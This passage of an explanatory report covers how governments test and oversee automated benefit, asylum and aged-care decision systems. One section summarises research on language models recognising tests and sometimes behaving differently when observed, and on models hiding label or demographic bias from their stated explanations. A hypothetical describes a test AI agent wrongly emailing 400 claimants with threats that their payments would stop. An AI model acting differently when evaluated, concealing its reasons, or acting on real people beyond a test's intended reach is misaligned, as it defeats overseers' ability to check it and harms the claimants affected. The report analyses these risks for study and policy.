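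Applicants can also respond to the system. The city's public entry listed the kinds of information the model used, including housing, assets and earlier benefits. A dishonest applicant could use the list to avoid a flag, and an honest one might send extra documents to explain a second address. Keeping the list secret would have made it harder for applicants to challenge the system.

These reactions affect the data used to train the next version of the model. If investigators examine only flagged applications, they will record no problems among the others, and a retrained model will rate similar applications as safe whether they are or not. The agency can avoid this by investigating a small random sample of unflagged applications.

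Little direct evidence exists on the size of these effects. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions in a working public employment system, notes that there have been few independent evaluations of such systems in use. Research on Germany's employment service, for instance, examined models that the service had not deployed. The claim that behaviour changes therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on a few cases such as Robodebt, where most recipients did not respond to the first letter.

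### Models that recognise tests

A large language model can behave differently in a test than in real use, because the text it receives in a test often contains signs of one, such as a multiple-choice format or an implausible story. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise these signs evaluation awareness. Smart Check could not behave differently in a test, because the same values for its 15 features always gave the same score.

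*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, so later models may do better still. Because Li and colleagues asked the question outright, their results are closer to an upper limit on what the models can recognise. The results don't show whether a model would consider the question unprompted, or act on the answer.

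Several models that can tell when they are being tested rely mostly on the test's format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models, most of them fairly small, and found that 24 recognised tests better than chance. The best score was 0.71, but it fell to 0.62 when the study separated format from purpose, for example by putting ordinary requests into the format of a test. Recognising format is still a problem for an agency whose test cases are tidier than its real ones, because a model could use that difference to tell them apart.

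The evidence that models then behave differently is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when the introduction mentioned a grader, and 12.2 per cent when it described the situation as real, so both introductions made them more careful. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less resistant to this kind of framing, but this was the only significant link of the 15 the researchers checked between their measures of awareness.

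*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reviews other experiments with conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open reasoning models gave much the same answers whether or not they had written that they might be in a test. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from the AI company Anthropic. When its researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the model became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

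Heidari and colleagues report that one evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it so often stated that it was being tested. A model that never mentions tests may still be aware of them. In Heidari and colleagues' own experiments on six models, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, but the researchers could still partly distinguish test prompts from real ones by each model's internal activity.

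None of these experiments used benefit claims or asylum files. Several measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, which has little to do with whether it summarises an interview accurately. The claim is therefore plausible but unproven for government casework. The risk is also easy to guard against. In a shadow run, the model receives the same files, instructions and format as in real use, so little in the input indicates a test. Invented cases, or an opening line announcing an evaluation, would remove this advantage.

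Reading a model's explanation of its answer is a poor substitute for such a test. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI coding agents, when grading text, gave higher marks to pieces labelled as the work of a more capable model, even though one model had written them all. The agents' explanations mostly did not mention the labels. The paper also cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which language models favoured female and Black candidates in realistic hiring tests, again without mentioning this in their explanations. To look for such bias, an agency can change one detail, such as the applicant's nationality, in copies of real files and compare the outputs.

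### The cost of finding faults late

Smart Check's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications before the city stopped it. Systems whose faults were found after launch have harmed many more people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

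Faults can also last for years, because nobody has a particular reason to look for them once a system has launched. A simple risk profile that the Dutch student-finance agency used in its checks on students contributed to indirect discrimination between 2012 and 2023 (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025). Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

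These failures are famous, however, and they probably make late faults look more expensive than they usually are, because a fault that an agency fixes cheaply the week after launch doesn't become a scandal. Delaying a launch for testing also costs money. If Amsterdam's projection of €2.4 million a year had been right, every three months of delay would have cost the city about €600,000 in lost savings, more than it spent on the whole project. Launching early and fixing problems as they appear may be sensible for software that sorts incoming mail, where staff can correct a mistake the same day. The case for testing first is much stronger when a wrong flag can delay a payment that somebody needs for rent.

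## When a government may test on real people

A wrong flag during a pilot can delay somebody's rent money or get a claim refused, just as it can after a launch. The same error in a back-test would only change the measured error rate. Live tests teach an agency more than back-tests partly because real decisions depend on the output, which is also why they can do harm. The people affected usually can't go elsewhere, as a shopper who dislikes a website's new checkout can, because only one agency provides the benefit they live on.

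### The objection to testing on claimants

Medical researchers deal with this problem largely by asking for consent, but a claimant's consent is harder to rely on. Someone who needs a decision by Friday may agree to anything, and may fear that refusing will look suspicious. Poor people would also bear most of the risk, because they deal with welfare agencies far more than rich people do, while much of the gain from a faster system would go to taxpayers and later claimants. And a person who meets the conditions for a benefit is legally entitled to it, so an agency can't defend a wrongful refusal on the grounds that it improved the agency's estimate of the error rate.

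Officials shouldn't assume that claimants would agree if asked. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose between waiting longer for a caseworker's decision, for example eight weeks, and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful refusal. Many people would accept slightly less accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were more reluctant. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

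These were hypothetical choices, and someone who has run out of money might choose differently. Still, most officials who design pilots are presumably not on benefits, so they may well make the same mistake. Asking people on benefits takes little effort, but an agency also has to be willing to take their answers seriously. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients about Smart Check and, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, went ahead with a pilot despite the council's sharp criticism.

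The usual reply to the objection is that launching an untested system is also an experiment, only larger and without controls. Robodebt was an experiment of this kind on several hundred thousand people. Suppose a fault causes a system to wrongly refuse 2% of claims. A pilot of 1,000 claims harms 20 people, and an agency that is watching closely will probably notice. A full launch harms 2,000 people in the first year if the agency handles 100,000 claims, and without a comparison group it may not find out why complaints are rising.

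This is a good argument against untested launches, but it doesn't alone justify a pilot, because the agency could also keep its existing process. That process may be harming people too, as Amsterdam's did when caseworkers wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. So a pilot seems defensible when, after all the harmless tests, the agency still doesn't know whether the new system would leave claimants better or worse off. Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise. If the agency already expects claimants to do worse and only wants to save money, it is accepting harm to them for the sake of the savings, even if it calls the exercise a pilot.

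### What a defensible test needs

Nobody should lose a payment to reveal a fault that a harmless test could find, so a shadow run comes first. It would have exposed Smart Check's bad threshold, for example. The pilot can then be used to learn what can only be seen when decisions have real consequences, such as whether caseworkers follow the output and whether claimants reply to letters.

Before the decision, the agency needs to tell claimants in plain language that they are in the pilot and give them the name of someone to ring. Otherwise they may put an odd decision down to their own mistake on the form. Some will behave differently because they know about the test, and the agency has to accept that this makes it less realistic.

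People in the test also need a way to opt out. Opting out is a real choice only if the old route is about as quick and the official who decides the claim doesn't know who opted out. If the system answers in a day and a caseworker takes eight weeks, a person with no savings can't easily choose the caseworker.

Opting out can also distort the results. Suppose 300 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and 80 per cent of honest claimants take part but only 20 per cent of dishonest ones. The pilot will then contain 7,760 honest claims and 60 fraudulent ones, a fraud rate of 0.8 per cent instead of 3. Fraud screening may therefore have to be tested mostly in the shadow run, which can cover all claimants without affecting them.

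The agency must be able to reverse the decisions, in practice as well as in law. It can repay a missed month of benefit but can't give back a tenancy, and an asylum seeker sent home in error may be beyond help by the time anyone notices. The agency can limit the danger by letting only favourable outputs take effect. The system may approve a claim, but if it would refuse one, a caseworker decides from the file without seeing the output. Mistaken approvals cost public money but don't leave a claimant short of money. However, this pilot can't show how people react to the system's refusals. The design also doesn't work where errors in either direction can hurt someone. In child protection, a low score may leave a child in danger, and a high one may lead to an investigation of a blameless family.

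Some losses will happen anyway. Since the participants take a risk mainly for other people's benefit, the agency should compensate them for losses such as bank charges and late-rent fees without making them prove negligence. In a small pilot this shouldn't cost much.

The pilot should have a limit on its size and length, but it can also be too small, as Amsterdam's may have been. If it has too few cases to answer the question, the participants have run the risk for nothing, so the agency should work out how many cases it needs before it starts. With a fixed end date, somebody has to decide whether to continue, so the pilot doesn't become the normal process by default.

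A government should also decide in advance what results would make it stop the test. Suppose an agency pilots a system on 1,000 claims and will tolerate errors in 2 per cent of decisions, about the same rate as its caseworkers. Experts recheck each decision within a few days, because appeals would take months and many people never appeal. The agency agrees to stop if the experts find nine or more errors in the first 200 decisions. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, this rule would stop the pilot by chance only about one time in fifty. If the true rate is 6 per cent, it would stop the pilot about 85 per cent of the time, before the system had decided the other 800 claims. The agency should also stop at once if there is a single very serious outcome, such as an eviction.

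Managers could write such a rule halfway through, but by then they would have spent money and made promises, and nine errors can easily look like normal early problems. Finally, the agency should publish the results, especially if the pilot failed, because otherwise another agency may try the same thing on other people.

### Pilots under the American memorandum

The US government's rules for its own agencies treat pilots differently. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the memorandum known as M-25-21, sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as someone's rights or access to government services. The safeguards include testing before deployment, human oversight and a chance to appeal.

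Pilots are exempt from these safeguards on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's Chief AI Officer must certify that it may go ahead, and the agency must track the certification centrally. "When possible", people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum safeguards "where practicable".

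There are reasonable arguments for an exemption. A full impact assessment is a lot of work for a two-week trial with 50 claims, and an agency that has to finish the paperwork first may skip the trial and go straight to launch. Some safeguards also depend on evidence that only a pilot can supply. The fourth condition keeps some protection in place, at least in principle.

The conditions are loose, however. The memorandum gives no figures for "limited". Australia's department processed 100,000 cases in the manual phase of Robodebt, and the wording does not clearly prevent an agency from calling something that large a pilot. The opt-out covers people who "may interact with the AI", which might not include a claimant whose file the software scores in the background. The official who certifies the pilot is also the one Vought tells agencies to appoint to champion their AI goals. In a full deployment,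 someone in the agency who was not involved in developing the system must review the impact assessment, but pilots are exempt from this review.

An agency that wants to drop a safeguard can do so more easily by running a pilot than by getting a waiver. Outside a pilot, the Chief AI Officer must justify the waiver in writing with a risk assessment of the particular system, recertify it every year and report it to the White House budget office within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law and government policy allow. A pilot needs only the certification and an entry in a central record. It might appear in the agency's annual public list of AI uses, but the duty to publish summaries covers only waivers and decisions that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact.

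The exemption can remove oversight and appeals when people need them most. A new system is likely to make more mistakes in its first weeks than after a year of corrections. Its staff also have the least experience of how it fails during those weeks, and certification doesn't help a claimant whose payment has stopped.

A narrower exemption would avoid much of this. The agency could postpone the parts of the impact assessment that need live evidence, such as measured savings, but would have to keep human oversight, notice and a quick appeal. An agency that can't provide these safeguards in a pilot with 50 claimants won't be able to provide them when the system covers 50,000. How much harm the current exemption does is unknown, partly because agencies don't have to publish their pilots.

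### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates live tests more closely. Its AI Act generally does not cover research and testing done before a system is launched, but Article 2(8), reproduced by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, excludes tests in real-world conditions from that exemption. The reason, according to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, is that such tests may have consequences for individuals.

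The main rules are in Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act, in the text the Council of the EU published in 2024. They cover tests of high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator supervises the development and testing of new AI. The high-risk list includes systems for public benefits, policing, migration and asylum. The system's provider, which can be the agency itself, must get its testing plan approved by an outside regulator, the market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires explicit approval.

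People must give informed consent before they take part. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask for their data to be deleted immediately. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why. It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The provider must report any serious incident and either mitigate it immediately or suspend the test.

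The conditions of a defensible test compare with the two sets of rules as follows:

| Condition | US pilots under M-25-21 | EU tests under Articles 60 and 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run first | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Notice and opt-out | When possible | Consent and free withdrawal, except in some police tests |
| Reversible decisions | No specific rule | Yes |
| Compensation | No specific rule | Ordinary liability law |
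| Limit on size | "Limited", with no number | No specific rule |
| Limit on time | "Limited", with no number | Six months, plus six |
| Stopping rule | No specific rule | Suspension after a serious incident unless the provider mitigates it immediately |
| Published results | No specific rule | No, but the authority must receive them |

The EU rules do better on most rows, but they also have gaps. The Act gives special protection to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but does not mention those who are vulnerable because they depend on the agency running the test. Relying on serious incidents is also a poor substitute for a stopping rule, since a system could wrongly delay hundreds of small payments without any one case seeming serious. The Commission must specify what a testing plan contains, and it could require the plan to include a maximum number of participants and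 a stopping rule.

The police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the people involved and that the provider deletes their data afterwards. The exception is sensible, because a test that can't hurt its subjects is close to a shadow run. Oddly, it doesn't cover other agencies. Taken literally, Article 60 requires a benefits agency to get every claimant's consent even if it stores the output where nobody can use it.

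The exception does not extend to migration and asylum authorities, which must still ask for consent. An asylum seeker may not believe the consent form's assurance that refusing will have no consequences. Both these authorities and the police register their tests in a non-public section of the EU database. Registrations of other tests are also open only to regulators and the Commission unless the provider agrees to publish them, so the public will often not know that a test is taking place. Sandboxes are more open, as the Commission's November 2026 rules for them, quoted in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), encourage the publication of project results so that others can learn from them.

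The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in more kinds of regulated product and left its rules on consent, duration and reversal unchanged. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in some other products, such as machinery, but does not carry over the rule on reversal.

The amendment's new dates matter more for government agencies. Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. But the European Parliament and Council delayed the main duties for listed high-risk systems until December 2027. For systems already in service by December 2027, public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly in the meantime.

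Article 60 covers only tests before launch, so for now an agency seems to face more requirements under the Act if it tests a benefits system than if it launches the system untested. Lawyers might dispute this, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among the delayed parts of the Act, and data-protection law applies to both tests and launches. If this reading is right, European agencies have a reason to call a pilot a launch, which is the reverse of the incentive in the US. Agencies would gain nothing from either label if claimants had the same protections in pilots and launches.

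### Tests of AI agents

A shadow run is simple for a system like Smart Check, because a score has no effect until somebody acts on it. An AI agent acts by itself, so it may send a letter, change a record or start a payment before the testers can decide to ignore the result.

Suppose an agency tests an AI agent that collects missing evidence for benefit claims. The testers tell it that everything is a simulation, but a configuration error leaves it connected to the agency's real email system. Overnight it asks 400 claimants for payslips and warns them that their payments will stop if they don't reply. It also writes to some of their employers.

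None of these people knew about the test, so none could have opted out. The American opt-out and the European consent rule help little here, because an agency can ask only the people it knows it is testing on. The EU rules do make providers liable under ordinary law for damage.

Instructions are a weak way to contain an AI agent. The agent may misread an order not to contact anyone, and it has less reason to be careful if the testers say that nothing is real. An agency that wants to prevent contact with claimants during a test should remove the agent's ability to contact them and have someone outside the project check that the agent can no longer do so.

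A test is realistic if the agent gets realistic inputs, even if its effects are restricted. The agent can work on the real mix of incoming files, with their blank fields, misspelt names and late payroll records, while its letters go to a dummy mailbox and its changes go to a copy of the database. Article 59 of the EU AI Act, in the Council of the EU text, already makes a similar distinction. It lets sandbox projects in areas such as public administration reuse personal data collected for other purposes, but only if this leads to no measures or decisions affecting the people concerned.

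This separation makes the test less realistic. If an agent writes to ask for a payslip and nobody answers, the case stops, so testers have to write the replies themselves or use old ones. Invented replies may be clearer than real ones, and a capable model may recognise them as part of a test and behave differently. The agency will therefore eventually have to allow some real effects, which it can add gradually. The agent might first draft letters for a caseworker to send, and later send a narrow type of letter itself, such as a request for a missing document, up to 20 a day. If every letter is faulty, 20 people will have received a confusing request by the time somebody checks the next morning, and the agency can phone them all that day.

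## What counts as a human in the decision

An official who sends out letters drafted by an AI agent can stop a bad one from going out, but an official who checks the next morning what the agent sent cannot. Laws and agencies use phrases such as "human oversight" for both arrangements, and sometimes for jobs in which the person can change nothing. A promise to keep a human in the decision therefore means little until the agency explains when that person acts and what they can do.

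### Before, during and after a decision

A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, so a mistake caught at this point harms nobody, but this takes a lot of staff time. If 100,000 claims a year each need ten minutes of review, the work takes almost 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time officials. An agency that can spare only two officials can give each claim only two minutes.

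With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. At an airport, for example, one border officer can watch a row of automatic passport gates and send a traveller to a desk. The officer may notice a pattern that an official approving single files would miss, such as refusals doubling since Monday. But a supervisor can only stop a mistake they notice in time. Software that cancels 500 benefit payments overnight finishes before anybody arrives at work, so this kind of supervision suits decisions that take effect slowly or are easy to undo.

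Under the third arrangement, review on request, the decision takes effect and a person reviews it only if someone affected asks. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey of oversight policies explicitly give people this right. Review on request costs little because most people never ask, but for the same reason it leaves most errors uncorrected. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong and one in ten of the people affected by those errors requests a review. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake will correct only 200 of the errors. Green adds that the request comes after the harm has begun, and that many people have neither the knowledge nor the means to make one.

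An agency can combine these. It might have officials approve every refusal in advance, supervise the automatic approvals, and offer a review of both.

### Three forms of policy

Green collected 41 documents: laws and bills, official guidance, and papers about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. The documents take three approaches to human involvement.

| Approach | Documents | Example | What it leaves open |
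|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20, all laws or bills | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Whether a token signature is enough |
| Human discretion | 14, ten of them about American risk assessments | Canada's directive, under which a person makes the final decision when the impact is high | Whether the person uses the discretion |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7, of which five are guidance | Washington State's law on facial recognition | What "meaningful" requires |

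The counts show which approaches exist, but not how common each one is, because Green deliberately sought out papers about the contested American tools.

Limits on "solely" automated decisions don't cover many of the systems people worry about. In courts and child protection, an official usually makes the final decision, so the limits don't apply. Where they do apply, an agency may be able to avoid them by having somebody sign the output.

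The documents on discretion were often replies to critics. Allegheny County, whose model scores families for the risk of abuse or neglect, stressed that supervisors had "full discretion" over which calls to investigate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their discretion in weighing it. In both cases, the freedom to disagree was a reason to accept a tool that makes mistakes. That reasoning holds only if people notice the mistakes, and Green doubts that they do so reliably.

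The seven documents that call for "meaningful" input are meant to rule out rubber-stamping. Green finds that none defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that the person must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the system's output.

### The data-protection standard

The most influential of these laws is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies as well as government agencies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing somebody a benefit has such effects. The article makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require the automated decision, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.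 The last exception matters most to governments, because a parliament can use it to authorise its own agencies to make automated decisions.

Regulators tried early on to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by simply having a person sign off on automated decisions. The EU's data-protection authorities, in guidance quoted by Green, required oversight to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". In 2020, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office likewise took the view that a decision a human had merely "rubber-stamped" lacked meaningful oversight.

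The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise people would have lost protection, because the bank, as the supposed decision-maker, would have had to explain a score it did not calculate, while SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have had no duty to do so.

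Under the judgment, what determines the outcome matters more than who signs the decision. Suppose an agency's officials refuse 98 of every 100 claims that software scores above 80, and approve nearly all other claims. A court could conclude that the score decides these claims, even though an official signed each one. But careful officials would produce the same figures if the score were very accurate and they agreed with it after reading each file. The judgment sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly", so a court would have to look at how the officials work. The case concerned two separate companies, so applying the ruling to an agency that both calculates the score and makes the decision also requires some extrapolation.

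The UK has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act puts into law a phrase that Green had found mostly in guidance. It doesn't define the phrase in detail, but ministers can declare by regulation that particular arrangements do or do not count.

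The same Act permits decisions with no human involvement in a wider range of circumstances, except where they use special category data, such as information on health or ethnicity, according to law firm Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. For many decisions, then, the UK no longer requires a person to be involved beforehand, only to intervene afterwards if asked. Decisions about disability benefits and social care will often still fall under the stricter rules because the files contain health data.

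The Information Commissioner's Office put draft guidance on the new rules out for consultation until 29 May 2026. Dechert summarises it as telling employers to assess the level of human involvement thoroughly and to be cautious about letting a tool make final decisions rather than only analyse candidate data. Employers also have to consider whether the outcomes are biased.

### Five conditions an agency can check

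An agency can't check whether human involvement is "meaningful" in general, but it can check the specific conditions that meaningful involvement requires. Three of these conditions, authority, information and competence, come from the documents Green surveyed. Officials also need time and freedom from penalty, because without them they can't make much use of the other three.

**Authority** means that the person can change the result in the case at hand without new legislation or having to persuade the software's supplier. An auditor can check that the rules grant this power and that the screen has a button for it. The auditor can also ask for ten recent cases in which somebody used the power.

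The person also needs **information** that doesn't come from the system, usually the original evidence. A reviewer who sees only "risk: 87" has no basis for disagreeing with the score. An explanation of how the system reached its output helps too, because a reviewer who knows that a second address raised the score can ask about it.

**Competence** means knowing the law, the subject and the system's usual mistakes. Testing decision-makers on old cases with known errors gives stronger evidence of competence than a certificate from a half-day course. The Home Office could have run such a test in its asylum pilot.

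**Time** is the easiest condition to measure. A reviewer with 60 files in a 7.5-hour working day has 7.5 minutes for each. If a careful colleague needs 20 minutes to read a typical file, the agency's schedule leaves time to read only 22 of the 60 files that carefully.

**No penalty for disagreeing** means that overriding the output should not leave an official worse off than accepting it. This condition can fail even if nobody threatens staff. If accepting the output takes one click, while replacing it takes a page of reasons and a manager's signature, staff who are behind on their targets will learn to accept it. Asking for reasons is still sensible, because nobody can check the overrides without them. The agency can reduce the imbalance by asking for a sentence of reasons whether the official accepts or overrides the output, and by not counting slower, contested files against the official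 who handled them.

An agency can check before launch whether a person meets all five conditions. Someone who fails even one cannot correct some of the system's errors, however conscientious they are, though a person who meets all five may still miss errors.

Three awkward cases give these results:

| Condition | Signs within seconds | Reads only an AI summary | Gathers the facts but can't change the result |
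|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information | Perhaps available, but unread | No | Yes |
| Competence | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Time | Usually no | Perhaps | Yes |
| No penalty | Perhaps | Perhaps | No power to disagree |

An official who approves 300 outputs in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each. That may be enough to confirm that a form has been signed or that a photograph shows one person. It is far too little to review a disputed claim with 40 pages of medical evidence, so an official who approves such a claim that quickly is mainly just signing it. A minimum time for all cases would be a poor rule, because it would waste effort on easy files and an official could meet it by leaving the screen open. A better test is to compare the time spent with the time a colleague needs to do the same check properly.

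An official who reads only an AI summary is harder to classify. Suppose an asylum caseworker has the authority and time to decide a case, spends half an hour on an AI summary of the interview, thinks carefully, and writes the decision. In most legal terms this looks like a human decision, because the software produced no score or proposed outcome. The reasoning in SCHUFA probably would not cover it.

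But if the summary leaves out the applicant's account of being arrested, the caseworker will decide a different claim from the one the applicant made, and thinking longer about the summary won't reveal the omission. The information condition is therefore met only if the caseworker also reads the transcript. An agency can partly check this by recording whether staff open the transcript.

### Australia's aged care algorithm

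The third column describes how Australia has assessed older people for help at home since November 2025. The programme, Support at Home, pays for services such as nursing and cleaning so that people can avoid moving into a care home. An assessor interviews the older person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level and another sets the person's priority in the queue.

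Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* reports that the department insists none of this is AI. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* likewise describes a rules-based algorithm. The distinction makes little difference to the older person, or to an assessor who thinks the rules have produced the wrong answer.

There are eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a mistake of one level changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' April 2026 analysis, *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Ideally, the designers would have set the levels by assessing many people, recording the care they needed, and checking whether those who received it did well. The analysis found no public evidence that anyone had done this. According to the analysis, experts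 instead estimated how much support a person with given answers would need.

The questionnaire combines 11 established assessment scales, each with its own error rate. According to the analysis, these errors compound. They may also partly cancel out, and nobody outside the department can say which happens more often. An error matters most for somebody close to the boundary between two levels, where a single answer might move them up or down.

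According to an internal email of October 2025 in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials called assessment delegates approve access to services and decide the funding level. But the law requires them to follow the method prescribed in the rules, which for Support at Home is the algorithm, so they are the legal decision-makers but have no choice about the level. According to SocialMag, a French news site, assessors still help to prepare the person's support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits the algorithm has set.

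Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance promised that assessors could override the tool. The government removed this power before the tool went live. A Senate hearing revealed that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates about the removal. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told reporters of her "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

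### Complaints, reviews and the Ombudsman's report

By the middle of 2026, people had made 989 requests for a review of the tool's decisions, compared with 170 requests under the old system in the whole of 2024–25. Liao gives the results of the 606 that the department had finalised by early June:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
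| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

Of the 224 decisions that the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 59 per cent. That is a poor record, but it doesn't give the algorithm's error rate, because people with strong grounds are more likely to ask for a review and to persist. If assessments continued at the previous year's pace of more than 200,000, fewer than one person in 100 asked for a review. That doesn't show that most decisions were right, because many of the others may not have known whether their level was correct. To find the error rate, experienced clinicians would have to do a blind reassessment of a random sample.

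In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight and review essential. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the assessment tool, long waits and rising prices among several problems that were too often speeding up older people's decline.

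In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that assessors had no legal power to replace its results, even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Orange City Life quoted Anderson as saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent".

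Several findings concern the other conditions for human involvement. The department had not adequately explained how answers become results, so neither assessors nor families could easily tell where a result had gone wrong. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had failed to verify that all assessors had the clinical qualifications their job required. An override depends on the judgment of the person using it, so this finding complicates the case for one. The department had also not carried out two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, one on explanations, review and published rules, and the other on a body to audit automated decisions.

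The department replied that it had tested the tool extensively, citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that led to changes in the classification algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A trial of the questions can show whether assessors understand them and how long an interview takes, but not what happens when the resulting level is binding and the assessor disagrees with it. Robodebt's pilot had a similar flaw, since it included compliance officers whom the online system then removed.

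Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people received a wrong one. The report is therefore good evidence that the system has no way to correct a bad result on the spot, but not that most results are bad. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, and others have compared the system with Robodebt, and this comparison needs the same caution. Both schemes took away officials' power to respond to what people told them. But Robodebt's averaging was known to be inaccurate, while nobody has yet measured the accuracy of the aged care algorithm.

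### The case for a binding result

The government's defence is that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and equitably. This is a serious argument, because an assessor who has spent two hours in someone's home will find it easier to raise that person's level than to lower it, and confident families will probably press harder than isolated people. The average step between levels is about A$9,600 a year. If assessors raised one in ten of 100,000 people by one level, the cost would be about A$96 million a year, and under a fixed budget other people would wait longer for their money. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level of help.

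However, the wait may not have been due to the budget. According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, the MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed a shortage of capacity among providers. If that is right, the government could have paid for some overrides that year without taking money from anyone else.

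A binding algorithm also guarantees consistency only for identical answers, and two assessors may record different answers for the same person. It may even make the answers less reliable. Suppose an assessor believes that a man needs level 5, but the tool returns level 4, and recording that he needs "full" instead of "some" help with washing would move him up. An assessor who could override the tool could leave the answer alone and write down why the level is wrong, but one who couldn't might change the answer out of sympathy. The department would then have a result that looks correct, a false record of the man's health, and no evidence of the fault in its rules. It is not known how often this happens.

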